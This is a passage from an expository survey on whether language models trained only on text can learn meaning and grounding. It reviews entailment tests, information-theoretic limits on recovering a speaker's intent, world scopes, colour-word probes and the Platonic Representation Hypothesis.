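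Merrill and colleagues calculated that estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also depends on p(yy), the probability of saying the same thing twice. People rarely do this, so estimating it badly adds little to a model's training loss.

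In an experiment with artificial text, the method separated entailed pairs of utterances from the others better than chance. Simulated Gricean speakers produced up to ten million texts in a language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world. A simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated the pairs better than raw counts did.

A more general theorem in the paper covers any relation between meanings. An ideal model's probabilities determine the relation as long as any two candidate assignments of meanings that disagree about it would give at least one text different probabilities. This is a mathematical counterpart to Sahlgren and Carlsson's argument that intents leave traces in text. However, the proof only shows that a rule for finding the relation from the probabilities exists. It doesn't provide the rule, and there may be no program that can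 compute it. The rule also depends on how meanings affect what people say, which a learner with only text would have to discover or assume.

Both theorems count against the claim that form carries no information about standing meaning. They fit Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies largely in relations between concepts. But someone could know every entailment between English sentences, including the one from "two cats" to "a cat", and still be unable to recognise a cat. Bender and Koller could therefore accept the theorems and still deny that such a person understands English.

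### The same test on real models

In 2022, Merrill and colleagues doubted that existing models estimated probabilities well enough to pass their test. Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried it on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using MNLI, RTE and two other collections of labelled sentence pairs. They took logarithms, which turns the equation into a score:

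score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The score should be near 0 if x entails y and higher if it doesn't. It separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, but in the wrong direction, with higher scores for the entailed pairs. The reversed test worked better on models that were better at predicting text. On the model whose training was tracked, the reversed test's accuracy rose sharply after about a billion tokens. The original direction worked better for sentences built around "and" or "or", and mostly for sentences about numbers.

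The most likely problem is the assumption that people avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that the previous five already entailed. After checking by hand, they found that such sentences made up 0.24% of Wikipedia, 0.50% of Yelp reviews and 1.88% of a collection of news stories. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement, sometimes for emphasis, as when a customer who found a lemon in his beer added "Not an orange- a lemon". Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

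They tested one possible cause, that people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the first sentence several times in the test should have restored the original direction, but it didn't. They also proposed that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, which encourages people to state the conclusion too. This could account for the reversal, but it doesn't predict why "and" and "or" behave differently.

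Word overlap could also explain the result. Entailed sentences often share words with the sentence before them, as in the pairs that fit HANS's overlap rule, and language models tend to give repeated words a higher probability. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with a sentence-length baseline, which doesn't rule out this explanation. The result is good evidence that the probabilities carry information correlated with entailment, but weaker evidence that the models represent entailment.

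The reversal also matters for the argument about form, because the researchers needed labelled pairs to find out whether a high score meant entailment or its absence. In principle, a few labels would be enough to choose the direction, a small version of the "toe hold" Bender thought a text-only learner would need. But the right direction varied by construction, so no single choice would work for all of English.

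### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

Entailment concerns standing meaning, but Bender and Koller defined understanding as recovering a speaker's intent, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls speaker meaning. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) calculated how often anyone could recover that intent from an utterance alone.

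In their model, M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context. The context includes everything else that speaker and listener share, such as the place, their relationship and the conversation so far. The uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is small, because people usually understand each other. The second is the information that the context adds. If p is the probability of recovering the right meaning from the utterance and N is the number of possible meanings, then

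p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(N − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Because p appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a chef has four equally likely messages for her staff. She says "We're out of food" when she wants a waiter to stop taking orders or an assistant to go to the store, and "It's late" for the other two. Someone who has only her words faces two equally likely meanings, so H(M | U) is 1 bit. If the context shows whom she is talking to, and that is enough to identify the message, then H(M | U, C) is 0 and the context supplies the whole bit. With N = 4, the ceiling is about 0.81.

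But the best possible guesser is right only half the time. The bound is loose because it depends on the amount of uncertainty, not on how it is spread. One bit of uncertainty could also mean that one meaning has a probability of 0.81 and the other three share the rest equally, and then the best guesser would reach the ceiling.

The limit applies to any representation computed from the utterance because computation can't add information, the same principle Pimentel and colleagues used in their argument about probes. A larger model or more training text would not raise the limit.

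### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can infer it, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines of television subtitles, each with one pronoun either stated or dropped. The pronoun was dropped in 20.3% of the lines. They ran a sample of the lines through six models with up to 14 billion weights and trained small networks to predict the intended pronoun from the models' vectors.

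The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in its figure and 0.94 in its text. A baseline that copied the visible pronoun, or guessed "I" if there was none, scored 0.85. The models did not do much better, even those also trained on images. Most of each score comes from lines where the pronoun is visible. If the baseline got all of those right, it got only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right, while a score of 0.93 would require getting about two thirds of them right.

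The ceiling also doesn't quite apply to the models. Cheng and Cotterell calculated it from thirteen forms of utterance, one for each of twelve pronouns and one for a dropped pronoun. The models received the whole line, and words such as "chewing gum" may help to identify the missing pronoun, so the ceiling for whole lines could be higher.

The second experiment used a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one of them, for example as "Darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They tried to predict the colour from the description alone, and counted a prediction as right if it was within distance ε of the target. At ε = 0.2, with each colour coordinate scaled from 0 to 1, they calculated a ceiling of 0.70, and every model scored below it. The ceiling was much looser for small ε.

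This result is weaker than the one about pronouns. To extend the theorem to colours, Cheng and Cotterell choose reference colours at least 2ε apart and round every colour to the nearest one. Their proof assumes that a prediction within ε of the target always rounds to the same reference colour as the target, which is false near the boundary between two reference colours. Suppose the reference colours are the corners of a square with sides of 2ε. The target is always one of four nearly identical shades around the centre, each closest to a different corner, and the description doesn't distinguish them. Predicting the centre is right every time, but the formula gives a ceiling of 0.25.

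The estimated ceiling of 0.70 may also be too low. The researchers had too many different descriptions to count, so they estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of a classifier trained on the models' own vectors. Any information in the descriptions that the classifier missed would lower the estimate.

### How much context a longer text supplies

The main objection to applying the theorem to language models is that language models rarely read one sentence by itself. Cheng and Cotterell treat the earlier conversation as part of the context, so the ceiling applies to a reader who sees only the current utterance, whereas the octopus had the whole correspondence. A novel might also mention that the chef had turned to her assistant, which would supply the missing bit and raise the ceiling in the example from 0.81 to 1.

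If W is the surrounding text, the contribution of context splits again:

I(M; C | U) = I(M; W | U) + I(M; C | U, W)

A text-only reader can use the first term, so only the second term and any ambiguity that remains in full context limit what the reader can recover. The experiments did not separate the two terms, and Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work. Giving the models the preceding subtitles would be an obvious start.

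The limit also concerns the information someone has when interpreting an utterance, not how they learned the language. A native Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle without seeing the picture would face the same limit. The theorem therefore supports the claim that words alone often leave a speaker's intent unclear, but it doesn't support Bender and Koller's claim that training on form can't teach a system what words mean.

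## World scopes and the claim that text-only training hits a ceiling

The octopus argument and the theorems about text concern what a learner could work out in principle. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) predicted that, in practice, models trained only on text would improve more and more slowly, and that further progress would need images, action and interaction with people.

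They sorted the experience a system might learn from into five world scopes, each wider than the one before:

| World scope | What the learner has | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A small, curated collection such as the Penn Treebank | Grammatical structure, similarity between words |
| 2. Internet | Web text, in the limit everything people have written | Richer grammar and meaning, across many subjects |
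| 3. Perception | Images, sound and touch | Things people can see and so rarely write down |
| 4. Embodiment | The ability to act and observe the result | Weight, texture, force, cause and effect |
| 5. Social | Goals that involve other people | The effects of words, and the intentions behind them |

BERT belongs to the second scope. Bisk and colleagues illustrated what it would miss by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with a small corpus might know only that all three words are nouns for things people can hold. With web text, it could also learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. With video, it could learn that oranges squash, though perhaps not how much force that takes. A learner that had handled all three would know that an orange feels like a baseball in the hand but, like a banana, has a peel and can be eaten.

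*Experience Grounds Language* illustrates the fifth scope with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone has painted "BULL" on the fence of a large field. A reader has to infer that the writer meant it as a warning, and that the bull is on the other side of the fence.

Bisk and colleagues gave two reasons why more text would not make up for the missing experience. People leave a lot unwritten because they assume that others see and hear the same things. Ordinary training also rewards good predictions on average, so getting rare events right improves a model's score very little.

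### Diminishing returns and meaning

"Experience Grounds Language" cited results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, as evidence of diminishing returns. Three models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion weights scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored about eight points higher than the best of them but still got about a quarter of the passages wrong.

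These figures are poor evidence for the prediction. An elevenfold increase in weights, from 1.5 to 17 billion, raised the score by a few points, and the next tenfold increase raised it by eight. If anything, the returns had grown. But four models that also differed in their training data are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

The prediction of a ceiling is separate from the claim that text can never yield meaning, although Bisk and colleagues also wrote that meaning comes from people's use of words, not from the words' statistical distribution. If a text-only model answered every question about oranges as well as a person does, it would have hit no ceiling, but Bender and Koller could still deny that it knew what "orange" means. Conversely, text might teach a model a great deal of meaning but not how hard one can squeeze an orange.

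Researchers can therefore look for a ceiling in particular areas by testing how much of the structure of colour, space or vision a model can learn from words.

### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether the vectors for colour words are arranged like the colours themselves. They used a survey in which 51 English speakers had named each of 330 colour samples. They compared the vectors for these names with the samples' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space (light to dark, red to green, blue to yellow) in which distances match the differences people see.

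The models were the large versions of three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Abdou and colleagues put each colour word into 366 template sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the results to get one vector per word.

Their first measure, Kendall's τ, covers the 18 most common colour words. It is the share of comparisons, such as whether "orange" is closer to "red" than to "blue", on which the two spaces agree, minus the share on which they disagree. The second measure is the selectivity of a linear probe that predicts the three colour coordinates. Selectivity here is the share of the variation the probe explains minus the share it explains in a control task with shuffled colours.

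| Vectors | Kendall's τ | Selectivity of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText (static vectors) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Counts of immediately neighbouring words | 0.14 | 0.72 |

A τ of 0.24 means the two spaces agree on about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so the correspondence is real but loose. Abdou and colleagues overstated the difference when they concluded that pretrained models encode the structure of colour markedly better than simple methods do. BERT's best layer scored only 0.01 higher than fastText, and the average over BERT's layers was lower, at 0.19. Simple statistics about which words occur together already captured most of what these tests detect.

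Model size seemed to matter, since the smallest BERT tested reached a τ of only 0.08. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well, and words that describe many different things matched it better. Frequent use in plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, although these come closest to telling a reader what colour something is. But the analysis covered only 18 words, so it could easily have missed an effect.

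Abdou and colleagues used the true colour coordinates to fit their probe. Quigley and Maynard (2026) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that a readout an experimenter supplies only for evaluation belongs to the measuring instrument, not to the system. By that standard, the probe is not part of BERT, so although BERT's vectors are arranged in a way that the probe can use, nothing in BERT connects "red" with anything red.

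People blind from birth face a similar limit, yet they learn a surprising amount. Abdou and colleagues cite research in which blind participants showed a striking understanding of which colours are alike. Xie and Alanwar describe studies in which blind people's knowledge of how animals look agreed with sighted people's in most respects, with colour showing the least agreement.

### Directions, colour codes and board games

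To pick out a colour, a model must connect words to colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested how easily a text-only model could make this connection from a few examples.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes their design. They drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character whose position illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". They gave GPT-3 examples for some of the direction words, then tested it on new grids and on related words that the examples had not covered. In the colour version, they gave it a few colour names with their RGB codes (red is 255, 0, 0) and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well on both tasks.

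Patel and Pavlick concluded that a large text-only model may learn enough conceptual structure for engineers to ground it with little data. This suggests that the "toe hold" Bender's text-only learner would need can be small. But the grids and colour codes were strings of characters, so GPT-3 connected words with a notation for space and colour. A system with a camera would still have to connect that notation with the camera's images.

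Board games allow a cleaner test, because the moves determine the position of every piece. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Probes recovered the state of the board from the model's internal vectors. When the researchers changed the encoded board, the predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, so the model was using this information to make its predictions. *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS* (2024) lists similar results for chess, where transformers learned to track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy.

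These experiments refute the idea that a sequence predictor can only learn which symbols tend to follow which. They are weaker evidence about learning from English, because a complete list of Othello moves fully describes the game, while a description of a kitchen omits nearly all the detail. The same paper also cites work by Vafa and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models could predict with high accuracy and still have inconsistent representations of the world.

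### Agreement between text models and image models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much more general claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as networks grow, they converge on a common internal representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data. If that is right, a model trained on text alone should eventually learn most of what it could learn from images.

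Their test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, an image model finds the k most similar images and a language model finds the k most similar captions. The score is the overlap between these two sets of neighbours, averaged over all pairs:

score = average of |Nₖ(image i) ∩ Nₖ(caption i)| / k

If an image's ten nearest images and its caption's ten nearest captions have three pairs in common, the score for that image and caption is 0.3. Huh and colleagues used ten nearest neighbors and found that better language models agreed more with image models.

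*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pairs to choose from. Its image model was DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and its main language model had three billion weights.

| Pairs to choose from | Overlap of ten nearest | Same nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A set of 1,024 pairs might contain only a few other vehicles to match to a photograph of a car, so both models choose them. In a set of millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two models of the same kind still agreed well in the larger sets, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the set doesn't explain the collapse. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the set's size, agreement between text and images stayed stable.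 The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but mostly disagree about which particular items are most alike.

To test whether the captions contained too little information, Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between text and image models, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. By a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, this agreement then reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models, though it reached 77–85% within single categories. That closer match within categories fits poorly with the conclusion that the models disagree mostly about fine detail.

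The reported trend is also in dispute. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the older models' trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The older models' trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. They too report that text and image models agree far less with each other than models of the same kind do.

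Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks can too, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of representations to estimate the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. After this correction, agreement about the overall arrangement largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods covered about 1% of the data, so they too reflect broad categories.

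Similar doubts apply to comparisons between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes part of their agreement to their shared architecture and finds it mainly in the layers that process the input.

Even rough agreement can be useful. Søgaard had suggested that a learner could match words to things just by comparing how the words relate to one another with how the things do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a test of this by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched image categories to their names without any paired examples. Their method classified 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10 correctly, against 10% for guessing. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, including cats, ships and aeroplanes, so the method needs only broad agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that, with paired examples, training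 a single linear map from a frozen image model to a frozen language model was enough for the combination to caption images and answer questions about them.

An intervention provides more direct evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly maps one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words not used in the fitting. The researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of one region of an image. The model then named a different object in that region, but not in other regions. This shows that a vector learned from text can function as a visual one. However, the vision-language model had also learned from text, so images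 alone might not have produced matching vectors.

Ramidi and Scharp reject the inference from shared structure to a common picture of reality. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things. Two networks could share structure because both learned from human choices about what deserves attention.

### What visual and bodily experience adds

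Early attempts to improve models' representations of words by adding images to their training had little success, although images should help if text leaves out what people can see. Yun and colleagues (2021) compared models trained on both images and text with text-only counterparts, and found no significant overall advantage in how they represented word meanings. Abdou and colleagues briefly tested two such models, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, on colour words, where pictures should help most. Their results were not much different from those of the text-only models.

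This counts against the expectation that perception would quickly help, but it isn't evidence that text is enough, because both kinds of model could lack the same knowledge. The early vision-language models were small, and their training may have done little to change what they had learned about words.

A comparison with people gives more support to the idea of a ceiling. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of several thousand words with ratings from large language models. The ratings covered abstract qualities, such as pleasantness, and how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each sense or by moving each part of the body. The models matched people best on the abstract qualities, less well on the sensory ones and worst on the motor ones. Models also trained on images matched people better on visual qualities.

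The world scopes would predict this order. However, the models were rating experiences they had never had, and a model that rates these inaccurately may still answer practical questions well. A person who has never played the violin may misjudge how much playing it involves the left hand and still know a lot about violins. The models with and without visual training may also have differed in other ways, which makes the benefit of images harder to measure.

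### The prediction and current systems

If the prediction was that text-trained models had nearly stopped improving in 2020, it was wrong. Koepke and colleagues note that text-trained models have since solved problems that researchers had thought fundamentally visual, such as answering questions about images, and have been used in robotics. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed the Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Bisk and colleagues had warned that such judges are easy to fool, so this result is better evidence of fluent conversation than of knowledge about physical objects such as oranges.

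It is also hard to attribute the leading systems' successes to text alone, because many of them learn from images, and their developers train them on human judgements of their answers and let them use tools. Ma and Narayanan argue that such feedback can ground a model even if it has no body. By their definition, grounding requires symbols to have consistent, causal connections to something outside themselves, and a digital environment can supply these connections, for example by returning the result when a model runs a program.

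A text-based assistant can act on files and adapt to a person's reactions without ever seeing an image. The world scopes therefore need not strictly follow the order Bisk and colleagues gave them, with perception before action and action before social life. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition, so their argument does not rule out a ceiling on physical knowledge.

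Access to images doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. Bisk and colleagues hold that a learner has not reached the third scope if it can succeed at its task without perception. Xie and Alanwar report that vision-language models often answer questions without using the image. They gave six such models images that conflicted with the accompanying text, and measured how far the models shifted towards the more reliable source. The models made between 11% and 82% of the shift an ideal observer would make, and many answers copied the text.

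They found the reverse problem in a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. When only the instruction identified the task, the policy completed the right task in 97% of trials. But in scenes whose layout had always identified the task during training, it ignored a changed instruction every time. Both results resemble the shortcuts that BERT learned from MNLI. A model trained on several kinds of input may rely on whichever kind is enough to fit the training data.

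Failures in current models are just as hard to interpret. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in several languages. On a rotation task in English, GPT-4o passed 1.9% of the time, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash never passed. GPT-4o had trained on images as well as text, so a lack of visual data can't be the whole explanation, even though the low scores resemble the ceiling that Bisk and colleagues predicted. GPT-4o also passed 26.9% of the time in Korean, where the rules of rotation are the same, so the scores must partly reflect how the models handled the questions.

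### A comparison that would isolate text

To test whether text-only training has a ceiling, researchers would need to train models that differ only in what they learn from. One group would learn from text alone. The others would use the same architecture and text, plus images, interaction with a simulated world, or human feedback. Each addition gives a model more data, so the text-only group should get extra text, including detailed descriptions of the same images and events. Otherwise, models trained with images could do better just because they had more information about what the images show.

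All the models should then answer the same new questions in writing, such as whether a particular sofa will fit around a corner. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes. If there is a ceiling, the text-only models' scores should level off while the others keep rising. If text is only a slower way to learn the same things, the gap should shrink as the models grow.

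A second measurement would be the number of paired examples each text-only model needs before it can apply its words to images or actions. Patel and Pavlick's results suggest that this number may be small, at least for directions and colours written as text. The measurement would show whether it is also small for real images and physical actions.

Existing studies have made parts of this comparison. Yun and colleagues used text-only counterparts, but with models of 2021 scale. Koepke and colleagues repeated their analysis of recent language models using only versions without later training on instructions or reasoning, and agreement with the image model still levelled off. This separates the effect of pretraining from that of later training, but the analysis measured the similarity of representations, not what the models can do.
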